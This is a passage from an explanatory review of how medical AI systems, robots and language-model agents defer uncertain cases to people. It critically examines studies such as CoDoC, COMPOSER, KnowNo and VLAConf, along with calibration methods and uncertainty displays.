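Both CoDoC rows in the table use settings that favour clearing healthy women. With deferral to two readers, CoDoC needed 1.4 fewer human readings per case than ordinary double reading, or about two-thirds fewer. The abstract gives the reduction in false positives as 25%, but the table's figures imply about 20%.

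Deferring to a single reader left that reader with only 15% of their usual workload. Compared with double reading, it produced fewer false positives but caught about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers. Dvijotham and colleagues call its accuracy superior to that of double reading.

The last row is good evidence that, at least on past records, the software's score can identify cases where radiologists do better. If CoDoC had sent cases to the radiologists at random, its results would have fallen between the software's and the radiologists'. Instead, they were better than both on both measures.

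Results from other tests were more limited. In one of two American data sets, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and cleared 90.9% of healthy women, compared with the radiologists' 84.5%, but the test set included only about 30 cancers. In tuberculosis screening with chest X-rays, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial products. For the other two, the researchers showed that no deferral rule based on the score could have helped significantly.

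All of these tests used decisions that clinicians had already made during routine work, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical setting as hypothetical. A radiologist who received only the difficult 15% of mammograms might read them more carefully or tire sooner.

In 2022, Leibig and colleagues in Germany simulated a system that cleared mammograms it was confident were normal and left uncertain ones to a radiologist. It also flagged highly suspicious mammograms as a safety net. On about 83,000 examinations from two screening sites that had supplied no training data, the software alone was less accurate than the radiologists. Combining the two raised sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0 compared with the radiologists alone, while the software triaged about 63% of examinations as normal. As with CoDoC, the combination did better than either alone, which suggests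 that the confidence score was informative.

The PRAIM study, published in 2025, followed 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites where radiologists could choose to use software of this kind. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women in both groups. The study wasn't randomised, so the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. It tested the software as a whole, including the labels on normal mammograms and the safety-net warnings. Because radiologists still read the mammograms labelled normal, the study doesn't show what would happen if nobody did.

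### A sepsis alarm that can abstain

COMPOSER, described in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021), is a sepsis alarm that abstains when a patient is too unlike those in its training data. Every hour, a network condenses the patient's measurements into a short list of numbers. A conformal test compares this list with two reference groups, patients with sepsis and patients without it. For each group, the test calculates the share of examples at least as unusual as the new patient. If this share is 5% or less for both groups, COMPOSER marks the patient as indeterminate and gives no risk score. This is like the empty prediction set described earlier, where no answer fits well enough.

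If new patients were exchangeable with the reference groups, at most about 5% should fail the test. But COMPOSER marked 14% to 28% of hourly readings without sepsis as indeterminate, and 6.5% to 14% of readings with sepsis. One likely reason is that the developers chose reference examples with few missing measurements and good predictions, so ordinary patients look unusual next to them. The 5% is therefore better understood as a setting than as a guaranteed error rate. In the typical cohort, only about 1% of patients with sepsis had all their septic hours marked indeterminate.

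The study covered 515,720 patients from two American health systems. In intensive care at the hospital that had supplied no training data, COMPOSER gave 85% fewer false alarms than an ordinary neural network (0.043 per patient-hour, compared with 0.296). This is hard to reconcile with the paper's other finding that 24.3% of COMPOSER's alarms were correct, compared with 23.0% of the ordinary network's. At those rates, if both systems caught about the same number of septic hours, COMPOSER would have given only about 7% fewer false alarms.

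The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the conformal test, because the ordinary network lacked COMPOSER's method of giving less weight to old measurements. If false alarms had been spread evenly over the readings, discarding a quarter of them would have removed only a quarter of the false alarms. A reduction of 85% would require either that the test pick out false alarms very well or that other parts of the system cause much of the drop.

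Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from a low-risk one. Unless staff are told what to do, COMPOSER abstains without really passing the case to a clinician. The researchers suggest sorting indeterminate patients by cause, so that missing data could prompt staff to order laboratory tests.

Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied two emergency departments in San Diego that began using COMPOSER. Nurses received an alert when the risk score passed a threshold, and could dismiss it or notify a doctor. They received about 1.65 alerts each per month and notified a doctor in over half of cases.

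The study included 6,217 patients with sepsis. Mortality was 10.3% in the 705 days before the alert was introduced and 9.5% in the 145 days after. A statistical model that adjusted for season, severity and other factors predicted 11.4% for the later period without the alert. The researchers therefore estimate that the alert reduced mortality by 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), or about 22 fewer deaths. More than half of that estimate comes from the predicted 1.1-point rise in mortality. The rise is plausible because the later period ran from December to April, and sepsis outcomes tend to be worse in winter. The observed fall of 0.8 points could easily be chance, and only one of the two hospitals had a significant reduction.

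Care showed signs of improving as the researchers intended, with 53.4% of patients receiving the full recommended set of early treatments, compared with a predicted 48.4%. But the study had no comparison hospital during the same months, and it didn't examine whether patients without sepsis received unnecessary antibiotics. It also tested the alert together with the accompanying training and attention, so it provides no separate evidence that marking patients as indeterminate saved lives.

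### Accuracy and deferral rate

Deferring more cases leaves the agent with easier ones. Khan and Ahmad (2026) measured this in *Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images*. Their system sorts photographs of skin lesions into eight categories. It combines three networks, each run 30 times with dropout, and defers the images with the highest uncertainty scores. The third column below is an estimate because it treats the reported accuracy as the share of images classified correctly, although that figure is at least partly an average over the categories.

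| Share deferred | Accuracy on the rest | Errors left per 1,000 lesions | Melanomas missed among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 103 | 13.8% |
| 10% | 93.2% | 61 | 9.2% |
| 20% | 95.1% | 39 | 6.5% |

The first 100 deferred lesions contain about 42 errors and the next 100 about 22, so each further referral prevents less harm. With the earlier costs of 50 and 1, referring both groups is still clearly worthwhile. The remaining lesions would cost about 2.5 each on average if the agent didn't refer them, so it should probably refer more of them.

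All three rows come from the same classifier, so the gain measures how well its uncertainty score identifies its errors. Deferring at random would have left accuracy at about 89.7%. The experiment doesn't show how many of the deferred lesions a dermatologist would have diagnosed correctly. All the images came from a single public collection.

### Language models as a second opinion

An uncertain case can also go to another computer system first. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, added a language model to COMPOSER. If the risk score is above 0.75, the system sounds the alarm as before. If it is between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model searches the doctors' and nurses' notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it, and a separate calculation ranks the possible diagnoses. The alarm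 then sounds only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model finds a suspected bacterial infection.

In records from 1,746 emergency visits, the share of alarms that were correct rose from 22.6% to 52.9%, while sensitivity stayed at about 72%. In a 20-bed department, false alarms would fall from about 18 a day to 4. Results were similar when the researchers ran the system live during another 754 visits. They report the accuracy of the alarms but not whether patients did better.

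The uncertainty band accounts for only part of this gain. A simpler language-model tool, applied to the same band of scores, had the same sensitivity in the records, but only 31.9% of its alarms were correct. The method used for the second opinion therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of which patients received one. The new system also used different thresholds, since the original COMPOSER raised an alarm at any score above 0.6.

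For agents that carry out longer medical tasks, *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* (Zhang and Fu, 2026) proposes deferral but doesn't test it. The commentary is about Quicker, a language-model agent that searches the medical literature and drafts treatment guidelines. Zhang and Fu want the agent to report how certain the evidence is separately from how confident it is in its reading of that evidence, and to defer when its confidence is low. If the agent correctly concludes that the trials of a drug are weak, that is a useful finding and no reason to defer. They suggest checking the agent's stated confidence against repeated answers, disagreement between models or the judgements of past guideline panels.

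### Objections to deferral

Cases that are hard for a model may also be hard for people. In the skin-lesion example, deferring 100 of 1,000 lesions reduces the errors from 103 to 61 only if dermatologists get every deferred lesion right. If they get 30 of the 100 wrong, the total is 91, and at 42 wrong there is no gain. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri calculated their overall scores as if experts were always right, so those scores are upper limits. CoDoC's results include the radiologists' mistakes, which makes them more convincing. A case that is hard to judge from the image alone may become easy if the clinician can get information the model lacks, such as a biopsy result.

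Deferral takes less of clinicians' time than having them decide every case, but more than full automation. The systems that Liu, Gallego and Barbieri tested handed over between a third and two-thirds of patients, and many clinics could not take on that much extra work. Long queues also change when the agent should defer. If a delay raises the penalty for a referral from 1 to 5, the agent should accept a 10% chance of error instead of 2%. Zhang and Fu warn that a system that abstains too readily can delay care and withhold good recommendations, so they recommend counting valid recommendations withheld as well as bad ones issued.

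Confident errors are a more serious problem because a confidence threshold cannot catch them. When Liu, Gallego and Barbieri deferred every heart-attack case on which any of the 50 networks disagreed, they deferred 60% of patients. All 50 networks agreed on any wrong diagnoses among the other 40%, so this method could not catch them. On the insurance data, so many patients had confident wrong diagnoses that the researchers considered the simple threshold unusable, although learned deferral still helped.

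A hospital can look for such errors by sending clinicians a random sample of the cases that the agent would decide alone. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2%, they would need to check about 149 cases and find no mistakes. A safety net like the one in German breast screening does the reverse, using the software to catch errors that radiologists make with confidence.

Abstention may also affect some groups more than others. COMPOSER marked 25% to 28% of readings without sepsis as indeterminate in intensive care, but only 14% to 16% in emergency departments. Its check for indeterminate readings is sensitive to missing measurements, so patients who receive fewer tests may be less likely to get a risk score. These patients lose the benefit of the alarm if staff treat the missing score as reassurance, but could end up better off if staff respond with a careful examination.

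Deferring the same share of cases in each group does not guarantee equal safety, because a model's confidence may separate right answers from wrong ones in one group but not in another. Deferral then lowers the error rate only in the first group. Khan and Ahmad used images mostly from people with lighter skin and did not measure performance separately for darker skin, so their gain from deferral may not apply to everyone. A hospital would need to measure, for each group, the deferral rate and the errors among the cases the model does not defer. It could then calibrate a separate threshold for each group, as with conformal prediction.

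## Robots that ask for help or stop

As with a clinical referral, a household robot can defer by asking the person who gave the instruction when the risk of an error outweighs the burden of asking. But a robot's task has many steps, and each step changes the situation the robot faces next, so it needs a confidence estimate that holds for the whole task.

### Asking when several options remain

The usual approach comes from Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, who introduced KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. It works as follows:

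1. The language model reads the instruction, a list of the objects in view and some examples from other scenarios. It writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right. Its probabilities for the five letters become the options' scores.
3. Conformal prediction sets a cut-off using past scenarios, and the program keeps every option that scores at least that much.
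4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose among the remaining options. The person stops the robot if the right one isn't there.

The multiple-choice format removes a bias in favour of short sentences. A language model computes a sentence's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its words, so a longer description of a step tends to get a lower probability even if the step is right. With multiple choice, the model scores the letters of the five options instead. Each letter is a single token, so a longer description doesn't lower an option's probability in this way.

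Suppose someone tells the robot to "place the bowl in the microwave", and a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The scores might be 0.55 for the plastic bowl, 0.31 for the metal bowl, and 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02 for the other options. With a cut-off of 0.28, both bowls remain, so the robot asks which one the person means. With a cut-off of 0.35, only the plastic bowl would remain, and the robot would go ahead. With a cut-off of 0.05, it would ask about three options.

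### What the guarantee covers

KnowNo lets the designer choose a success rate, such as 85%. Ren and colleagues use the stronger form of the conformal guarantee, which applies to the calibration set the robot actually has, so the designer can be 99% confident that the robot will complete at least 85% of new tasks. They calibrate with 400 scenarios, which means the robot has to aim for about 89% coverage to provide that guarantee. Labeling the scenarios took about four hours for multi-step tasks and an hour and a half for single-step tasks.

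The guarantee assumes that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios, that the person answers correctly, that the text given to the language model describes the scene accurately, and that the robot can carry out the steps it chooses. The method fails, for example, if the person picks the metal bowl. If people answered wrongly 5% of the time and the robot asked for help in two-thirds of tasks, the success rate could fall about 3 percentage points below the target.

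As with any conformal method, the guarantee holds even if the scores are poorly calibrated, but the robot then asks more questions. Ren and colleagues point out that the prediction sets are smallest on average when the scores match the true probabilities.

How often the robot asked for help depended on the language model. Most of the experiments used Google's PaLM-2L, and with it the robot asked for help in 67% of kitchen tasks. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E regardless of content, the robot's plans still met the 85% target, but it asked for help in 86% of the tasks.

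### Results in simulation and on real robots

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with several alternatives in simulation. A robot arm had to rearrange blocks and bowls based on ambiguous instructions, such as moving "a few blocks" or putting one object "next to" another. Across 200 trials for each method and type of ambiguity, KnowNo stayed closest overall to the 85% target.

The most informative comparison is with Simple Set, which uses the same scores but adds options, from the highest down, until their total passes a chosen level. In the bowl example, the top two options total 0.86, so a level of 0.90 would require a third. Simple Set works only as well as the model's own probabilities. Another method asked the model 20 times with different examples in the prompt. It often did well, but it took 20 times the computation, and sometimes all 20 answers missed the right option.

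Ren and colleagues then tested two real robots. The first, an arm, sorted three toy foods according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which the language model knew. The second, a mobile robot in an office kitchen, moved objects or threw them away. Some of its instructions, including the one about the bowls, were ambiguous or potentially unsafe. The target was 75% for sorting and 85% for the kitchen. They adjusted Simple Set so that it planned correctly as often as KnowNo.

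| Test | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0 |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0 |

The paper's main claim is that KnowNo reduces human help by 10% to 24%. These appear to be percentage points, since the 14% reported for each real robot is the difference between 72% and 58% for one and between 81% and 67% for the other. The 24% comes from the simulation, at particular success levels. In the sorting test, the share of trials with at least one question fell only from 100% to 92%, so a person still had to be available for almost every trial.

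The kitchen results also show that the guarantee is a poor guide to how often the robot errs when it acts without help. The robot acted without help in 33% of tasks, and 13% of all its plans were wrong. Some of those failures may have been harmless, because a person stopped the robot when no listed option was right. But if all of them happened when the robot acted alone, 39% of its unassisted plans were wrong. A designer worried about dangerous mistakes, such as putting a metal bowl in a microwave, would need to measure the error rate of unassisted plans separately.

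In the kitchen, the robot completed tasks 11 percentage points less often than it planned them correctly, which left the completion rate below the 85% target. KnowNo's confidence covers only the choice of step, so it doesn't account for physical failures such as the arm dropping a bowl.

### Calibration over a whole task

Suppose a robot calibrates each of ten steps separately, so that each is right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, all ten steps are right in about 90% of tasks (0.99¹⁰). If the errors always occur together, all ten are right in 99% of tasks.

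Lin and colleagues give a simple example of why calibrated confidence in each step doesn't determine the chance that the whole task succeeds. An agent has two steps, and each succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated for both. Multiplying gives 25% for the whole task. But if one coin flip decides both steps, the true rate could be 50% or zero. It is 50% if both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, and zero if the first succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails.

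A robot's steps also break the exchangeability that conformal prediction needs, because its earlier actions determine what it sees later. KnowNo avoids this by treating a whole task as one case. Each calibration task's score is the lowest score the model gave to a correct option at any step. If those scores were 0.80, 0.35 and 0.90, the task's score is 0.35. Conformal prediction then finds a cut-off for the task scores, and the robot applies the same cut-off at every step. This works because the lowest score passes the cut-off exactly when all the scores do.

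The robot asks more questions in longer tasks. If the scores at different steps were independent, 90% coverage over ten steps would require about 99% coverage at each step. The cut-off would have to be low enough to admit all but the lowest-scoring 1% of correct options, and many wrong options would pass too.

The lowest score works for setting a cut-off, but it isn't a probability of success. In the example with ten steps at 99%, the lowest score is 99%, while the true success rate may be 90%. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares the lowest score with the last step's confidence and the average over all steps. If nine steps have a confidence of 99% and one early step has 50%, the last step's confidence is 99%, the average is 94% and the lowest is 50%. Multiplying all ten gives a 46% chance of success, assuming independent errors. An average can almost hide the one step that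 is likely to make the task fail.

Work in 2026 has moved towards estimating the success of the whole run directly. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses past runs with known outcomes to learn a function that turns the token probabilities from a complete run into one probability of success. This is useful for judging finished work, but a robot needs a warning before it causes damage. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* instead forecasts success at every step and scores each forecast against the final outcome with the Brier score.

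Lin and colleagues define calibration for such running forecasts separately at each checkpoint, so that early and late errors can't cancel each other out. Of the runs that receive a 70% forecast at a given checkpoint, for example, 70% must go on to succeed. In their experiments with software agents, combining the checkpoints hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs. Oh and colleagues give a weaker definition that requires discrimination rather than calibration, because successful runs need only have lower uncertainty on average than failed ones.

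### Teams of robots

KnowNo could control a team by treating it as one robot that takes several actions at once, but the number of options grows too fast as robots are added. If each robot has 10 possible actions, three robots have 1,000 combinations and ten robots have 10 billion. The language model could list a few combinations instead of all of them, but it has trouble finding valid ones for larger teams.

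In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024), robots choose their actions in turn. Each robot's language model receives the task and the choices made so far, then picks from that robot's own actions. With ten robots, this means ten questions with ten options each. Each robot has its own prediction set, so a person can see which one needs help. If a prediction set contains more than one action, the robots first try choosing in a different order, and they ask a person only after a fixed number of attempts.

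The guarantee covers the whole team's mission. Wang and colleagues report that their method requires fewer requests for help and less computation than the single-robot approach, and that the advantage grows with team size. The guarantee assumes that every robot carries out its actions without error and that the positions of all objects are known.

### Confidence in vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model turns images and an instruction directly into movements, so it has no list of options to show a person. Its confidence has to reflect both whether it chose the right action and whether it will carry that action out successfully. Zollo and Zemel (2025) tested how well the model's own probabilities capture this in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*.

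Zollo and Zemel used models that choose each movement as a series of tokens. OpenVLA, for example, picks seven tokens, one for each dimension of the movement, including the gripper. They averaged the probabilities of the chosen tokens and treated the result as the chance that the robot would complete the task. They tested four models on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Each model made 500 attempts at each set of tasks.

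The probability of a movement may be a poor measure of whether the robot will succeed, because it reflects how sure the model is about what to do next. If a robot can reach round a glass equally well on either side, it may give each movement a probability of 50% even though the task is almost certain to succeed. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* uses a similar two-step example to show that even a perfect policy's action probabilities can be irrelevant to whether it succeeds.

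Zollo and Zemel still found some useful information in the probabilities. Models with higher success rates had better Brier scores. For OpenVLA and MolmoAct, expected calibration error also tended to be lower at higher success rates. The other two models, whose tokens don't correspond to separate dimensions of movement, showed no clear trend.

Confidence became better calibrated until about halfway through a task, then stopped improving or got worse again. A robot that has failed a task by knocking over a bottle can still have high confidence in its next movement.

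They tried two corrections. In the first, another language model rewrote the instruction in 20 ways, and they averaged the robot's confidence over all the versions. For OpenVLA, this reduced calibration error by up to about 40%. In the second, they applied Platt scaling separately to each dimension of movement, because the error differed by up to a factor of two between dimensions. In some cases, this lowered the error by almost 20% compared with a single correction for all dimensions.

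Both corrections leave the robot's movements unchanged, so they can't prevent a failure unless something else uses the corrected confidence. Zollo and Zemel sketched a rule that would stop a robot putting a wine bottle on a rack if it was close to an object and its confidence was among the lowest 10% for that stage of the task. In one example, the rule would have stopped the robot before it knocked the bottle over, but in another it would have interrupted a successful attempt. Such a rule would probably cause false alarms, because 10% of all attempts fall below the confidence threshold at each stage. If the robot checked five times and the results were independent, 41% of attempts would fall below the threshold at least once.

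### Failure detectors

Models that produce continuous movements have no token probabilities, so researchers use the numbers that a model computes internally instead. FAIL-Detect, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2025, looks for failures using only data from successful runs, so researchers don't have to collect failures, which can damage a robot. SAFE, which Qiao Gu and colleagues introduced the same year, trains a classifier on the internal numbers from both successful and failed runs, and aims to detect failures in tasks the classifier wasn't trained on.

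*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) warns that a detector trained only on successes can mistake an unfamiliar scene or instruction for a failure. The unfamiliar-scene monitors that Römer and colleagues tested had this weakness.

VLAConf combines the two approaches. It measures how unfamiliar a situation is compared with successful demonstrations, then uses Platt scaling, fitted to a small number of successes and failures, to convert that measure into a probability of success. It attaches a random list of +1s and −1s to each moment in the demonstrations and trains a small network to predict them. At each position in the list, the best prediction for a situation is the average of its random labels. If the situation appeared once, that average is +1 or −1, and its square is 1. If it appeared 100 times, the labels mostly cancel, and the square is about 0.01 on average. A large squared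 output therefore indicates a rare situation. The network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but not after it.

Huang and colleagues compared this method with token probabilities and with Zollo and Zemel's rewritten instructions. The table shows averages over three sets of LIBERO tasks for a version of OpenVLA.

| Method | Calibration error, before moving | Brier score, before moving | Calibration error, halfway | Brier score, halfway |
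|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.212 | 0.222 | 0.092 | 0.176 |
| Rewritten instructions | 0.036 | 0.170 | 0.028 | 0.165 |
| VLAConf without step number | 0.041 | 0.169 | 0.066 | 0.166 |
| VLAConf | 0.034 | 0.161 | 0.119 | 0.107 |

Always forecasting the average success rate for each set of tasks would give a Brier score of about 0.16 to 0.17, so none of these methods clearly beats a constant forecast before the robot moves. Huang and colleagues point out that rewriting the instruction gives a low calibration error mainly because it keeps every forecast close to the average. This method also takes 713 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 65 for VLAConf.

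VLAConf looks much better halfway through a run, but the comparison may overstate its advantage. Huang and colleagues measured progress in successful runs up to the moment of success, while failed runs presumably continued until a time limit. The halfway point might therefore be step 60 in a success but step 150 in a failure. Few successful demonstrations would last 150 steps, so VLAConf could recognise a failure partly from the step number. The version without the step number barely improved when given half the run. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these results are retrospective, since the halfway point is known only after a run ends.

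They also tested VLAConf on π0.5, a model that outputs continuous movements and succeeded in about 91% of attempts. VLAConf gave a failed run lower confidence than a successful one 88% of the time, compared with 73% for a simple classifier trained on the same internal numbers. If the scores are bell-shaped, a detector with this accuracy could catch 80% of failures while raising false alarms in 20% of successful runs. In 1,000 attempts with 90 failures, it would catch 72 failures and interrupt 182 runs that would have succeeded, so fewer than three in ten alarms would be correct.

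The results from a physical robot arm are weaker. The last column below gives the Brier score of a constant forecast equal to the task's success rate.

| Task | Successes | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score of fixed forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put cup on table | 48 of 50 | 0.10 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put duck in cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.05 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold towel | 24 of 48 | 0.16 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

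Huang and colleagues conclude that the confidence "remains informative on physical rollouts", but it did slightly worse than the fixed forecast on all three tasks. The fixed forecast has a small advantage because it uses success rates known only afterwards. For towel folding, though, always reporting 50% would have beaten the robot's confidence even without that information.

### Training confidence on outcomes

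The methods above leave the robot's policy alone. Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, changed the policy itself so that its token probabilities would reveal likely failures. The training pairs a moment from a successful run with one from a failed run of the same task, at a similar fraction of the way through. If c₊ and c₋ are the policy's confidence at these two moments, the loss is

max(0, 0.2 − c₊ + c₋)².

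The loss is zero when the confidence in the successful run is at least 0.2 higher than in the failed run. If the confidence is 0.80 in the successful run and 0.75 in the failed one, the loss is (0.2 − 0.05)², or 0.0225, and training pushes the two values apart.

Godwin trained OpenVLA in this way on 350 starting situations from ten longer LIBERO tasks and tested it on another 100. Before training, the chance that a failed run had lower confidence than a successful one was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. Afterwards it averaged 0.74 across three repeats of the training. Godwin compared confidence at fixed steps, 130 and 260, so the length of a run could not reveal its outcome, though it might have for VLAConf.

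After retraining, the average success rate fell from 58% to 55%. The three retrained policies completed 58, 54 and 53 of the 100 tasks, so the drop could be due to chance. A real drop is also plausible, because a failed run usually contains many correct movements, and training lowers the policy's confidence in those too. A simple classifier using the original policy's internal numbers reached 0.64 without changing any movements, and the difference from 0.74 was not statistically significant. The classifier is probably worth trying first. Godwin did not test calibration, alarms or stopping, and claims no safety benefit.

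### Does better confidence prevent failures?

In KnowNo's experiments, asking for help prevented failures. The share of correct plans rose from 41% to 76% in the sorting test and from 62% to 87% in the kitchen. This improvement came from the human answers. Simple Set achieved the same plan success but asked more often, so better calibration reduced the number of questions needed.

Most results for vision-language-action models are about predicting failures. The main exception is a simulated experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which a robot with low confidence briefly handed control to a more capable policy and then took it back. The experiment used 300 attempts by π0.5.

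| Who received help | Share helped | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 88.7% |
| Random attempts | 9% | 89.7% |
| Least confident, by VLAConf | 10% | 94.7% |
| Least confident, by VLAConf | 30% | 92.0% |
| Everyone | 100% | 92.3% |

With help on 30 attempts, 10% of the total, 18 more attempts succeeded than without help. If the other attempts turned out as before, at least 18 of those 30 would otherwise have failed, far more than random selection would be expected to catch. Another detector reached a 93.0% success rate with the same amount of help, only five fewer successes.

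The experiment shows that a good confidence ranking can reduce failures when capable help is immediately available. Huang and colleagues chose which attempts to help using the confidence over each complete run, so they did not test an alarm that operates during a run. A real robot would have to decide without knowing how its confidence will develop.

### Is stopping safe?

Helping with every attempt led to fewer successes than helping with only the least confident 10%. The difference is within the margin of error, but it suggests that an interruption can spoil an attempt that was going well. The expert policy succeeded in 97.7% of attempts when it had control throughout, so the handovers may have caused some of the failures.

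The danger of stopping depends on when the robot stops. KnowNo pauses between steps, when the arm usually isn't in the middle of a movement. A monitor for a vision-language-action model may raise an alarm while the robot is pouring hot water or holding a glass with a slipping grip, and freezing then could cause an accident. Waiting for better information is also risky, because confidence in Zollo and Zemel's experiments was most reliable around the middle of a task, when the robot may already have touched the object.

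Lin and colleagues therefore argue that an agent should estimate how much an intervention would improve the outcome, as well as how likely the run is to fail. Suppose a robot has a 30% chance of breaking a bottle if it continues. Before it grasps the bottle, asking a person might reduce that risk to 2%. Once it is carrying the bottle with a loose grip, stopping in mid-air might raise the risk to 60%, while setting the bottle down on the nearest surface might reduce it to 10%. The robot's confidence is 70% in both situations, but it should pause to ask a person only before it grasps the bottle. If it is already carrying the bottle, it should keep moving and set it down.

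To choose between continuing and intervening, the robot needs to predict the outcome of continuing and of each way of intervening. Zhong and colleagues' safety shield does a basic version of this by approving a movement only if the robot could still brake safely afterwards. None of the experiments described here on confidence in vision-language-action models tested whether stopping a physical robot during a task prevented harm.

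## What clinicians and AI agents do with a stated uncertainty

A claim made in 2019 is that probabilistic methods make agents more interpretable as well as safer. A calibrated probability can help people judge how far to trust a recommendation, but only if they respond to it sensibly. A nurse who reads a well-calibrated 40% risk as "probably fine" gains nothing from the calibration. The same applies to computer systems that use these probabilities, such as a language-model agent that consults a specialised medical model.

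### Ways of presenting uncertainty

| Form | Example | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 15% chance of pneumonia | Know the probability at which to act |
| Spread of estimates | 15%, with estimates from 5% to 40% | Judge whether more information could change the decision |
| Interval | Glucose between 61 and 159 | Prepare for both ends, and for values outside them |
| Set of answers | Pneumonia or heart failure | Choose without knowing which is likelier |
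| Flag | "Elevated risk of error" | Check the case, and trust the designer's threshold |
| Refusal | No result | Decide without the model |

*Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) recommends showing confidence beside a single prediction and overlaying it on a forecast over time. One clinician compared this to asking colleagues, who give an opinion and say how sure they are.

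The spread of a risk estimate is harder to use than the probability itself because how much it matters depends on the decision. Kompa and colleagues describe two patients whose estimated risks of heart disease are 55% and 65%, with standard deviations of 7.6 and 15.3 percentage points across resampled models. They suggest flagging the second patient as needing more information. But if a doctor would treat anyone above 20%, the second patient is almost three standard deviations over the threshold, and more information would probably not change the decision. If the threshold is 60%, both patients are close enough to it to justify another test.

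A flag saves readers from comparing a stated chance of error with their own threshold, but the designer has to pick the same threshold for every reader. If the flag appears only when the chance of error is 10% or higher, a doctor who would want a second opinion at 2% can't tell a 1% case from a 9% one.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* points out that a prediction set doesn't have a well-defined best use, and that it is especially unclear how experts should combine one with knowledge that the model lacks. With calibrated probabilities, a reader who knows how good or bad each outcome would be can choose the action with the best expected result. Suppose a model gives pneumonia a probability of 60% and heart failure 30%, and the doctor notices a sign that wasn't in the model's input and is four times as common in heart failure as in pneumonia. She can update the odds from 2 to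 1 in favor of pneumonia to 2 to 1 in favor of heart failure. She couldn't do this if she saw only the set {pneumonia, heart failure}, because it doesn't show how likely each diagnosis is.

### An AI agent with an uncertain X-ray model

*Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, by Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues, tested how an AI agent responds to different forms of uncertainty. The researchers trained a network on 137,593 chest X-rays to detect eight findings, such as fluid beside the left lung, and used Monte Carlo dropout to get a standard deviation for each prediction. When the network began to overfit, its predictions stayed close to 0 or 1 but their standard deviation rose, so the standard deviation seemed useful as a warning of confident errors.

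An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then received the results for 500 new X-rays. For each finding, the agent either accepted the network's answer or escalated it by ordering another step, such as a second reading by a radiologist or a CT scan. Each case went through four versions of the prompt, which differed only in the data they contained.

| | Raw numbers | Yes-or-no flag |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | The network's output | "Elevated risk" or "normal", calculated from the output |
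| Prediction and uncertainty | The output, its standard deviation and typical values for comparison | "Elevated risk" or "normal", calculated from both |

A simple statistical model, fitted on separate X-rays, produced the flags.

Before involving the agent, the researchers measured how well the network's predictions and uncertainty could identify its errors. The chance of ranking a wrong prediction as riskier than a right one was 0.74 with the prediction alone and 0.77 with both. The 95% interval for the gain was 0.014 to 0.033, so the uncertainty added a little information.

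The format made a bigger difference to the agent. Given the uncertainty as raw numbers, it escalated 63% of the network's errors, no better than the best possible use of the prediction alone. With the flag it escalated 79%, a gain of 16 percentage points. The flag also raised this share by 11 points when the flag used no uncertainty estimate. A hospital could therefore get much of the benefit without dropout by turning the network's ordinary output into a flag.

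The study classes findings with above-median uncertainty as unreliable. Among these, confident misdiagnoses, in which the agent accepted a wrong answer, fell from 8.5% with raw numbers to 2.7% with the flag. The agent had the uncertainty data in both conditions, so the whole drop came from the format.

Much of that drop probably came from accepting fewer answers. The agent escalated 66% of the unreliable findings with raw numbers and 84% with the flag, so the share it accepted fell from 34% to 16%. If the error rate among accepted answers had stayed the same, confident misdiagnoses would have fallen from 8.5% to 4.0%. Only the remaining 1.3-point drop would reflect a better choice of which answers to accept.

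The experiment doesn't measure how much work escalation adds. Each X-ray has eight findings, and on average four of them are in the unreliable half, so an 84% escalation rate in that half means more than three escalated findings per X-ray. One second reading could cover several of them, but many patients would still need extra work.

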